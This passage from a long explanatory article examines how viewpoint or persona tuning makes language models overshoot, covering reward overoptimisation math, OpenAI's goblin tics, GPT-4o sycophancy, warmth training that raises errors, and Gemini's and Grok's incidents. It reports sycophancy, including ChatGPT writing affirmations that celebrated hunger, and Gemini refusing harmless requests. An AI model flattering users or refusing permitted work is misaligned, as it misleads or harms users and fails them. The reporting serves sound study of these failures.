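The first term doesn't depend on π. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore π*, or, leaving out the rescaling:

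π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

Now suppose that the reward measures how typical a text is of the persona, compared with ordinary text. A natural choice is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability in the persona's writing and its probability in ordinary writing, r = log(p_persona / p_ref). The optimum becomes

π* ∝ π_ref · (p_persona / p_ref)^(1/β)

If the starting model writes ordinary text, so that π_ref equals p_ref, a β of 1 reproduces the persona exactly. A smaller β raises the ratio to a higher power, so the tuned model overshoots the persona. The formula then matches Bordalo and colleagues' formula for human stereotypes, with θ = 1/β − 1 and ordinary text as the comparison group.

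If a trait appears in 2 percent of ordinary texts and 10 percent of the persona's, then with β = 0.5, texts with the trait get a weight of 0.02 × (0.10/0.02)² = 0.5, and texts without it get 0.98 × (0.90/0.98)² = 0.83. The trait's share is 0.5 / 1.33, or about 38 percent. The table repeats this calculation for three invented traits of people who support rent caps, assuming the traits occur independently. These figures illustrate the formula and don't come from an experiment.

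| Trait | Ordinary texts | Supporters' texts | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for abolishing private landlords | 2% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 38% | 95% |
| Mentions the cost of living | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| Concedes a point to landlords | 40% | 30% | 35% | 30% | 22% | 10% |

Real supporters mention the cost of living six times as often as they call for abolishing landlords. In the tuned model's outputs at β = 0.25, calls for abolition are more common than mentions of the cost of living, and concessions are rare. Each change exaggerates a real difference between supporters and other people.

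The KL penalty limits how far tuning exaggerates a trait, but it doesn't stop the trait at the intended level. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and points out that every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability, so the model can't collapse onto a single answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, argues that maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The formula is consistent with both claims, since a trait with a 95 percent share hasn't eliminated every other answer but is still far above 10 percent.

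Real reward models are not exact log-ratios. Their scale is often arbitrary, and doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so a β of 1 has no special meaning in practice. Training may also stop long before it reaches the optimum.

An LLM judge may not use the persona's real habits. Suppose it gives 1 point to an answer that calls for abolishing landlords and 0 to any other. The optimum then multiplies the trait's odds by exp(1/β), regardless of what real supporters write. Starting from 2 percent, the share would be about 53 percent at β = 0.25 and over 99 percent at β = 0.1. A judge that gives full marks to any recognisably pro-cap answer would be safer in one respect, because a fiercer answer would earn nothing extra, but it would still push the model to take the supporters' side every time.

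### When a higher score means a worse answer

In the landlord example, the imitation improves with a little training, then gets worse with more. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall for general answer quality. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models to predict those labels. They then trained a language model to score highly on one of these smaller models, which only approximated the gold model.

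The copy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R = d(A − B log d)

where A and B depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results. In this setting, a KL penalty acted like stopping early. It limited how far the model moved but didn't make the answers better at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

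Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same equation fits such methods well when GPT-4's choices between answers replace the gold score. Smaller models, and models held closer to the starting model, extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length. A political slogan might be another such feature, though the experiments didn't include one.

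How far a model can safely move depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the attainable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K passes log M, moving further brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. If the charity went from 300 comparisons to 3,000, the formula would allow it less than a fifth more improvement.

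Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. As in the earlier work, the gold standard was another model, this one with 70 billion parameters. The formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the best gold score for their smallest reward model, but a formula with log M in place of its square root did almost as well.

If these results apply to tuning a model to sound conservative, the imperfect score would be a judge's rating of how conservative an answer sounds, and the gold score would be how well the answer matches what conservatives think. Both scores should rise while the model is too centrist. Once the model is more extreme than real conservatives, the judge's rating should keep rising while the gold score falls. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured the two scores for a political view.

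### Raters who prefer familiar text

Human raters can cause a different distortion. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people prefer text that is typical, meaning familiar and predictable. They represent a rating as

r = true quality + α log π_ref

where α is the weight that raters give to typicality. Substituting this into the optimum gives

π* ∝ π_ref^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality/β)

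When two answers are equally good, only the first factor matters. With invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the exponent is 3, and a 60 to 40 split between the answers becomes 77 to 23. The same effect across many possible answers pushes a model towards one stock reply.

To check whether raters have this preference, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset of ratings, where both answers in a pair had the same correctness score. The more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since a predictable answer can also be clearer. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, so they can't be used directly in the formula for whole answers.

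Unlike the log-ratio reward, which favors distinctive traits, a preference for typical text suppresses rare ones. If the starting model seldom calls for abolishing landlords, for example, this preference would make such calls rarer. It can still contribute to a caricature when the model's most likely answer is already a stereotype. Prompted models tend to portray members of a party as too similar, and raters who reward the most familiar version of a conservative would reduce the remaining variety. Typicality therefore explains why a tuned model might repeat the same talking points, but not why those points would become more extreme.

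### Can imitation overshoot?

Supervised fine-tuning seems to avoid much of this overshoot. Its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the data, so if the model is more extreme than its examples, more training should correct the error. By this reasoning, a model trained to imitate moderate conservatives should end up moderate.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) provide the strongest support for this objection in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question agree. They proved that this chance differs between a model and its target population by at most √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the model. Excess uniformity must therefore disappear as the model's probabilities approach the population's.

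They then fine-tuned four small open models on real answers to three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the models agreed with themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two real people from the same demographic group agreed with each other. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio for every model and survey stayed within 10 percent of the human level. This is good evidence that imitation training doesn't have to make a population look too uniform.

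But the result depends on having enough of the right data. The survey answers contained the public's disagreements, which a partisan dataset leaves out. Training on a small dataset could also move the ratio away from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B started close to that level, but early training on one survey raised its ratio to 2.22 before more data brought it back down. Graham and colleagues used 200 examples or fewer. The ratio also measures only variety, so a model could match the human level even if it swapped the majority's and minority's answers.

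Imitation can overshoot even on a simple task. Geng and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate answers with nine headings wrote an average of 24.6. One reason may be that a language model continues its own text. If it has a fixed chance of writing another heading after each one, a chance of 89 percent gives an average of nine headings, and 96 percent gives about 25. A small error at each step is therefore enough to cause a large overshoot, and once the model has written a tenth heading, its answer no longer resembles any training example. A tirade could grow in the same way, as each angry sentence makes another more likely.

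The objection therefore holds best near the training data. Fine-tuning moved Graham and colleagues' models hardly any further than few-shot prompting did on economics questions, where each training answer could correct an overshoot. No training example corrected the models' answers about prisons. If the starting model links views on tax and sentencing too strongly, the tuned model can match its training data on tax and still overshoot on sentencing.

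## Cases in released products

Released products have shown the same faults that researchers produce in the laboratory, with tuned behaviour appearing in the wrong situations or more strongly than intended. The causes are harder to establish in products because outsiders can see the answers but not the training, so most public evidence about the causes comes from the companies themselves.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

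OpenAI used to let ChatGPT users choose a personality called "Nerdy". Its system prompt described a playful mentor who is passionate about science and philosophy and deflates pretension. OpenAI also trained its models with reinforcement learning, using a reward meant to encourage the nerdy style.

OpenAI's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in late 2025, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52 percent. Complaints that the model was overfamiliar had led the company to check for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include it. The increase didn't look alarming at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so both words may still have been rare after the increase.

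The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation connected it to the Nerdy personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other response.

That concentration doesn't prove that training was responsible, because a prompt for playful language might lead a model to mention goblins even if no reward had ever favoured them. OpenAI therefore examined the reward as well. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had written for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for the answers containing those words.

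If creatures had no effect on the reward, it would favour them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 in favour. If those 21 datasets were independent, a reward unaffected by creatures would favour them in 16 or more about once in 75 audits.

The answers may have scored higher for their playfulness rather than for the word "goblin" itself, since an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout. OpenAI could have checked this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. The effect on the model would be similar either way, because training also reinforces words that merely accompany the quality the trainer wanted, and even a small bonus can have a large effect when the KL penalty is weak.

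OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without it. For example, if the rate with the prompt doubled from 1 in 100 answers to 2 in 100, and the rate without it were 78 times lower, that rate would double from 1 in 7,800 to 1 in 3,900. A tester who read a few hundred answers without the prompt would probably see no creature words before or after the increase.

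The nearly equal proportions suggest that training hardly tied the creature metaphors to the nerdy prompt. If the model had learned to use them only when asked to be nerdy, the rate without the prompt should have stayed flat. In the earlier example of a general lean and a topic-specific lean, almost all of the change would be in the general lean.

OpenAI thinks the habit of mentioning creatures also passed from one round of training to the next. The reward gives higher scores to playful answers, some of which happen to mention a creature, so the model mentions creatures more often in the answers it generates during training. OpenAI reuses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model trained on them has a stronger habit. A model trained only to imitate examples tends to mention creatures about as often as the examples do, so the habit keeps growing only if something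 adds to it in each round, such as a reward that favours creatures again.

GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and similar creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered users the Nerdy personality. That personality had produced two-thirds of GPT-5.4's mentions, which fell after OpenAI withdrew it in March 2026. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. A search of its fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

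For later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it could only add an instruction not to mention creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

This is the best documented of the product cases, but the account is OpenAI's own. The word counts and the reward audit are direct measurements. OpenAI says the evidence suggests that Nerdy training caused the habit elsewhere, which is an inference from those measurements. Some other reward or dataset in the same training run could have made mentions of creatures more common both with and without the prompt. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare their ordinary answers. It reports neither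 that comparison nor any counts from a model trained after the fix. Because it removed the reward and filtered the data together, a later drop in mentions of goblins wouldn't show which step had worked.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The aim, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective. Instead the model became sycophantic, which means that it told users what they seemed to want to hear. VentureBeat (2025) described uncritical praise for virtually any idea. Some answers were dangerous. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

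OpenAI's first explanation was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

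Adding a second training signal can make training favour flattery even when the main signal gives honesty a higher score. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 1.0. Training on the main signal alone would favour the honest answer. If the two signals have equal weight, the honest answer scores 0.75 and the flattering one 0.80, so training favours the flattering answer.

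OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the release, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. The trial used measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it partly measured the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. Gao and colleagues deliberately built the same weakness into their experiments, in which the score used for training can keep rising while the quality it stands for falls.

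OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. Restoring that version brought back more balanced answers, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the sycophancy. It is less certain which part did, since OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change may have contributed. OpenAI published no measurement of sycophancy before and after the update, and no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal.

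### Training models to be warm

A controlled study gives firmer evidence that a friendlier style can change what a model tells people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. The training data was 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, which GPT-4o had rewritten in a warmer tone. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve each reply's meaning and factual accuracy, so only the style was meant to change.

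The tuned models made more factual mistakes. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The starting models' error rates had ranged from 4 to 35 percent. The gap was wider when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
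| Only the question | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The paper's summary reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which are larger than the average for any of the four tests and presumably come from particular models and kinds of message.

Fine-tuning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. After this training, the models' error rates ranged from 3 points above to 13 points below those of the starting models. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, compared cold and warm training in only two models and reported significant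 differences in about 90 percent of conditions. With GPT-4o added, the share fell to 79 percent.

The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so lost restraint is not a good explanation either. They also kept their general knowledge and mathematical ability, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on a knowledge test. Asking for warmth in a system prompt affected accuracy similarly, but less strongly and less consistently than fine-tuning did.

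Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned the association from human writing, in which people often soften or withhold the truth to stay on good terms. This resembles persona inference, in which training on a warm tone makes the model answer more like a person who avoids contradicting others. A simpler explanation may be that some rewritten replies had lost a correction or a caveat. The researchers checked only a random sample of 50 for changes in meaning.

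The study used imitation rather than rewards from users, so its results can't show what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025. But they make OpenAI's problem look less like an accident of one update, because a company that wants only a friendlier tone may also get a model that agrees with false claims, even when nobody rewards agreement.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to create pictures of people and tuned the feature to show a variety of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, later explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that a user who asks for football players or someone walking a dog should see a range of people, but a user who asks for a white vet or a particular historical setting should get an accurate picture.

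Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini generated images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that it apparently refused to show white people. Google turned off the generation of images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

Raghavan gave two causes. The tuning for variety had not allowed for requests where variety was clearly wrong, and the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, so it treated harmless requests as sensitive and refused them. The first fault was in which requests the tuning covered. A request for "a football player" has no single correct ethnicity, so varied pictures are reasonable. The range of historically accurate pictures of German soldiers in 1943 is much narrower, so Gemini could have got the soldiers wrong even with exactly the amount of variety Google wanted.

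Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics, including Elon Musk, called Google "woke". Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group. The pictures can't establish Google's motives, since a deliberate policy and a badly limited adjustment could produce the same images of soldiers.

The case is weak evidence about training because Raghavan doesn't say what "tuning" meant. Google may have changed the weights of Imagen 2, the model that generated the images, or added words about diversity to users' requests. If it added words, the fault lay in an instruction with no exceptions, and the case has little to do with how fine-tuning generalises. Raghavan also gives no figures for how often Gemini made either mistake.

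### Grok's antisemitic posts

Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on the social network X. In June 2025, Musk announced a rewrite of Grok and asked users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). In early July, xAI changed Grok's public system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that the new prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect views as long as it could support them.

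On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and made broad claims about people with Jewish surnames, as described in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

At first it was unclear whether the fault lay in the training or the instructions. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quoted a statement xAI made that day, which mentioned both training and updating the model. According to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, the computer scientist Talia Ringer, judging from outside the company, thought xAI had probably begun quietly releasing its next model, Grok 4, and would have to retrain it.

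A few days later xAI blamed the instructions and said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". It said that an update to the surrounding software late on 7 July had brought back old instructions, which remained active for 16 hours. xAI said that it had run experiments to find the lines responsible, and Willison (2025) quotes the three that it named. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, the old code made Grok susceptible to the content of users' posts, including extremist ones.

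Such experiments can show that the posts depended on those lines, but they can't rule out training as another cause. A differently trained model might never have praised Hitler under the same instructions. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) concluded that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed, although this too was an inference.

Axios reported that on 5 July, Grok had written that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. The instructions that xAI restored on 7 July can't have caused that post. It might have come from the change xAI made to the public prompt that weekend, or from the model's training.

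The *New York Times* tested the effect of the instructions more directly by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage FlowingData (2025) quoted. A version for businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. A prompt that asks for a political attitude can evidently change a model's politics a great deal without moving every answer in the same direction.

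According to SpaceDaily, Grok 4 also looked up Musk's posts on X before answering a user who asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. In tests by the news agency AFP, Grok referred to Musk only on certain questions. Such a search could tilt an answer towards Musk's views even if xAI had never trained the model to express them.

### Later measurements of Grok's politics

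xAI continued to present Grok as an alternative to liberal chatbots. In March 2026 Musk and the company promoted Grok 4.20 as the least "politically correct" one, as Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, reported. Brookings tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

Audits differ on where Grok ended up politically. In a large study of Americans' perceptions, which covered the major models released by late summer 2025, participants rated Grok the most left-wing, according to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. Stray and colleagues found that Grok was the only one of five models whose default answers didn't win more approval from liberals. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used longer role-play conversations and placed Grok slightly right of centre, while the other seven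 models leaned left.

A model can average near the centre while giving extreme answers. On a seven-point scale, a model that answers half the questions with 1 and half with 7 has the same average as one that always answers 4. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* found a similar pattern in Grok 4, which was left of centre on average but more likely than the other models to take maximalist positions. Promptfoo is a software vendor, though it published its method.

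A model's answers can also depend on who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a score from a single prompt combines the model's own leaning, how far it accommodates the user it infers, and the political balance of the questions. Two careful audits could therefore place the same model on different sides of the political centre.

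In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had scripted users reveal a randomly assigned political identity in conversation and then ask six assistants the same questions. On abortion, Grok declined to take a position in 85 percent of its answers. When it did take one, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), it averaged about 4 with strongly liberal users and close to 0 with strongly conservative ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also shifted between these two groups, from 8.4 to 4.8.

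The figures for Grok come from only 122 answers, and extreme assumptions about the refusals could reverse the result. Timoneda also compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3. The newer version no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones, although its average position stayed about the same. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI made this change through training, instructions or a filter.

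None of these audits measures exaggeration directly. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) comes closer. Koch and Posztos compared biographies of American politicians on Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. They used a classifier that estimates whether the author of each sentence supports conservatives or liberals. For 1,022 politicians, they also had an independent left–right score based on votes in Congress.

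As politicians' voting records became more conservative, the biographies seemed more conservative on both sites, but about twice as steeply on Grokipedia (a slope of 0.437 against 0.210). The difference between the two sites was roughly

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

where a positive shift is to the right. A Republican with a score of 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, and a Democrat with a score of −0.6 moves 0.07 to the left. At about −0.3 the two terms cancel out, so the average Democrat's biography hardly moves. Someone who compared only party averages would see favouritism towards Republicans and miss that the most liberal Democrats had moved left.

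This comparison uses Wikipedia as its reference rather than the politicians themselves, so if Wikipedia understates real differences, some of the extra steepness could be accurate. The classifier also can't distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's positions at greater length, although the ratio stayed close to two among articles of similar length.

Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. This would be consistent with the exaggerated party differences that other models produce when prompted, and it would mean that xAI's political tuning need not be the cause. Having models from other companies write the same biographies would help show whether it is.

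## How to measure spread and exaggeration in a tuned model

Audits placed Grok on different sides of the political centre, partly because they used different kinds of questions and compared the answers with different baselines. A tester can avoid some of this confusion by first deciding what to measure.

| Question | Measure | Reference | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the viewpoint spread? | Average shift on topics absent from training | Starting model | Topics the tester left out |
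| Did the model overshoot prompting? | Amplification | Few-shot prompted model | What real people think |
| Did it overshoot people? | γ, or a scale anchored to real groups | Survey answers | Tone, and anything the survey didn't ask |
| Is the text a caricature? | CoMPosT's exaggeration score | The same model's texts without the persona or without the topic | Extreme positions that stay on topic |
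| What did nobody think to check? | Word counts, automated search, activation differences | Starting model | Whether the difference matters to users |

### Scoring a text for caricature

CoMPosT measures how much a persona displaces the topic in a model's writing. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 forum comments as a conservative person on personal care and style, one of their topics. For comparison, it also wrote 100 comments as just "a person" on the same topic (the default-persona texts) and 100 as a conservative person with no topic given (the default-topic texts).

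The first step checks for individuation, meaning whether the persona makes a recognisable difference to the text. Software turns each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier is trained on 80 percent of the comments and then predicts whether each remaining one came from the conservative or from the default persona, "a person". An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a text that can't be told apart from the default is not a caricature. This step ruled out very little, since the classifier's average accuracy was above 0.95 for every persona when the prompts imitated an interview.

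The second step measures exaggeration. Cheng and colleagues compared word frequencies in the default-topic and default-persona texts and kept the words that were significantly more common in one set. The conservative's words included "government", "values" and "traditional", while the topic's words included "products" and "skincare". They averaged the embeddings of each group of words and subtracted one average from the other:

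axis = average of persona words − average of topic words

A text's cosine similarity to this axis is higher when the text resembles the persona words more than the topic words. The final score places the tested texts between the two defaults:

score = [tested − default-persona] / [default-topic − default-persona]

Suppose the average similarities are −0.10 for the texts with no persona, 0.30 for those with no topic and 0.18 for the comments being tested. The score is (0.18 + 0.10) / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.70. The comments are 70 percent of the way from ordinary talk about skincare to what the model writes when given a conservative persona and no topic.

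The score becomes unstable when the two defaults are close together. If they were −0.10 and −0.05, a change of 0.02 in the tested texts' similarity would change the score by 0.4.

Cheng and colleagues scored 15 personas on 30 topics, each in a general and a more specific version. The highest scores came from general, uncontroversial topics such as health and relationships. Scores fell as they narrowed "health" in steps to a question about what had helped someone's mental health in a dark period. A broad topic may give the model so little to discuss that it falls back on the persona. The nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored highest in the forum setting. These results come from the 2023 version of GPT-4 and are only weak evidence about current models.

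The score is better at detecting off-topic politics than overly extreme politics. A comment on skincare that turns to limited government will score high, but a demand to abolish income tax may score low when the question is about income tax, because it uses many words about the topic. In the forum setting, the liberal and conservative personas had the widest gaps between their scores on uncontroversial and controversial topics, which fits this limitation.

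The persona words can also be odd. When given no topic, GPT-4 mostly wrote gadget reviews for the "man" persona, so its persona words included "laptop", "battery" and "performance". The persona's score on the topic of how to know if you love someone therefore partly measures how much the answer resembles a laptop review. The words for "woman" included "vacuum" and "cleaner". Cheng and colleagues point out that GPT-4's texts for women contained gender stereotypes despite their low scores, so a low score doesn't rule out stereotyping.

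They checked that each word fitted its own end of the axis better than the opposite end, and they read through the word lists. Neither check shows that readers would call a high-scoring text a caricature.

### Replacing the persona prompt with a tuned model

The same method could work for a tuned model, with the tuning replacing the persona prompt. For the tenants' charity, the tested texts would be the tuned chatbot's comments on gardening. The starting model's comments on gardening would replace the default-persona texts, and the tuned chatbot's comments when given no topic would replace the default-topic texts.

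Given no topic, a chatbot trained on examples about rent may write about rent, so the persona words would be "landlord" and "tenancy". The score would then detect mentions of rent in the gardening answers but could miss a left-wing view of gardening that never mentions housing. Training also changes style, so if the examples were academic, the persona words might include "empirical", and a dry but apolitical answer about roses could score as a caricature.

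A control model trained on balanced answers in the same style could reduce the second problem. Its gardening comments would replace the starting model's, so both sides of the comparison would share the academic tone. Cheng and colleagues tested only prompted GPT-4, so a tester should first try the score on texts known to be genuine or exaggerated, such as gardening comments by real housing campaigners and deliberate parodies of them.

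### Comparing a model with people

Some survey measures can detect a political shift but not an overshoot. On the Pew questions, Graham and colleagues summarised each model by subtracting its match with Republicans from its match with Democrats. For a simple case, suppose everyone in a party gives the same answer, with Democrats at 0.4 and Republicans at 0.6 on a scale from left to right. If the model's answer is m, the summary equals

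|m − 0.6| − |m − 0.4|

A model at 0.6, where the Republicans are, scores −0.2. A model at 0.9 gets the same score because it has moved equally far from both parties. The overshoot is visible only in the separate matches with each party, which both fall.

The summary cannot exceed the distance between the parties' own answers, so questions on which the parties agree pull the average toward zero. On the 2020 survey about guns, the left-leaning economics model scored +0.21 and the right-leaning one scored −0.03. On the survey about automation, both scored +0.01. A tester looking for a partisan shift should report the divisive questions separately.

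Aldahoul and colleagues used a scale that can show overshoot. They asked 41 models 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 American voters and set the average strong Democrat at 0 and the average strong Republican at 1. The median voter was at about 0.30. Across all combinations of model and issue, about half of the positions were below 0, and about 3 percent were above 1.

A position below 0 can still be within the range of strong Democrats' views, because 0 is their average. If their views are spread evenly around it, half of them are below 0 too. The share of the real group that is more extreme than the model is more informative. For a model tuned to be conservative, the comparison group should be the one the trainer had in mind, which may be ordinary conservatives rather than strong Republicans.

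### Open answers or fixed choices

Graham and colleagues' tests on criminal justice show how much the answer format matters. When the models had to pick between two options, the left-leaning economics model chose the left-coded one every time, the balanced model 95 percent of the time, and the right-leaning model 26 percent of the time. In free-form answers, which the judge scored from 0 to 1, the left-leaning model was 0.31 away from the balanced model and the right-leaning model was 0.21 away. Compared with balanced data, left-leaning data therefore seems to have had almost no effect in the two-option test, but a larger effect than right-leaning data in the free-form answers.

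Two-option questions also make it hard to recognise a moderate. Aldahoul and colleagues scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then used the variance of a model's answers to measure its inconsistency. With only these two values, the variance depends entirely on the average m:

variance = 1 − m²

Because the format has no mild answer, a model with a mild view on every issue and a model with extreme views in both directions can both have an average of zero and a variance of 1. The measure therefore can't distinguish them.

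On the survey questions, the models' mean variance was 0.60, close to the 0.61 of strong partisans and below the median voter's 0.79, although the paper's introduction places most models near the median voter in inconsistency. By the formula, a variance of 0.60 means about 82 percent of answers fall on one side, compared with 73 percent for a variance of 0.79.

A model's answer to a fixed-choice question sometimes depends on the order of the options rather than on politics. The base version of Mistral Nemo supported every policy when "Support" came first and opposed every policy when "Oppose" came first. Testers can catch this by asking each question with the options in both orders.

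The wording of the instructions can also affect the results. Aldahoul and colleagues asked the survey questions again with different instructions and measured agreement with the original answers by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When they reworded the instruction, kappa averaged about 0.7, which they describe as essentially no change in the models' positions. If chance agreement is 50 percent, however, a kappa of 0.7 means that about one answer in seven changed. That may hardly affect an average over 46 questions, but it could reverse a finding about one issue.

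### What the Political Compass measures

Several studies of viewpoint tuning, including Chen et al. and Agiza et al., have used the Political Compass test. Respondents rate how strongly they agree with 62 statements, and the test converts their answers into an economic and a social score, each from −10 to +10. Its scoring formula is not public.

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examines what affects models' scores on the test. It describes earlier work by Röttger and colleagues (2024), who found that models changed their answers when forced to choose one of the test's options, and changed them again after small rewordings or when they could answer freely. A score from one wording of a forced-choice test may therefore not predict what a model would say in a conversation.

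Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks: classification, conversation, question answering and summarisation. They then ran the test with ten prompts and several settings for generating text, which produced 2,693 complete results.

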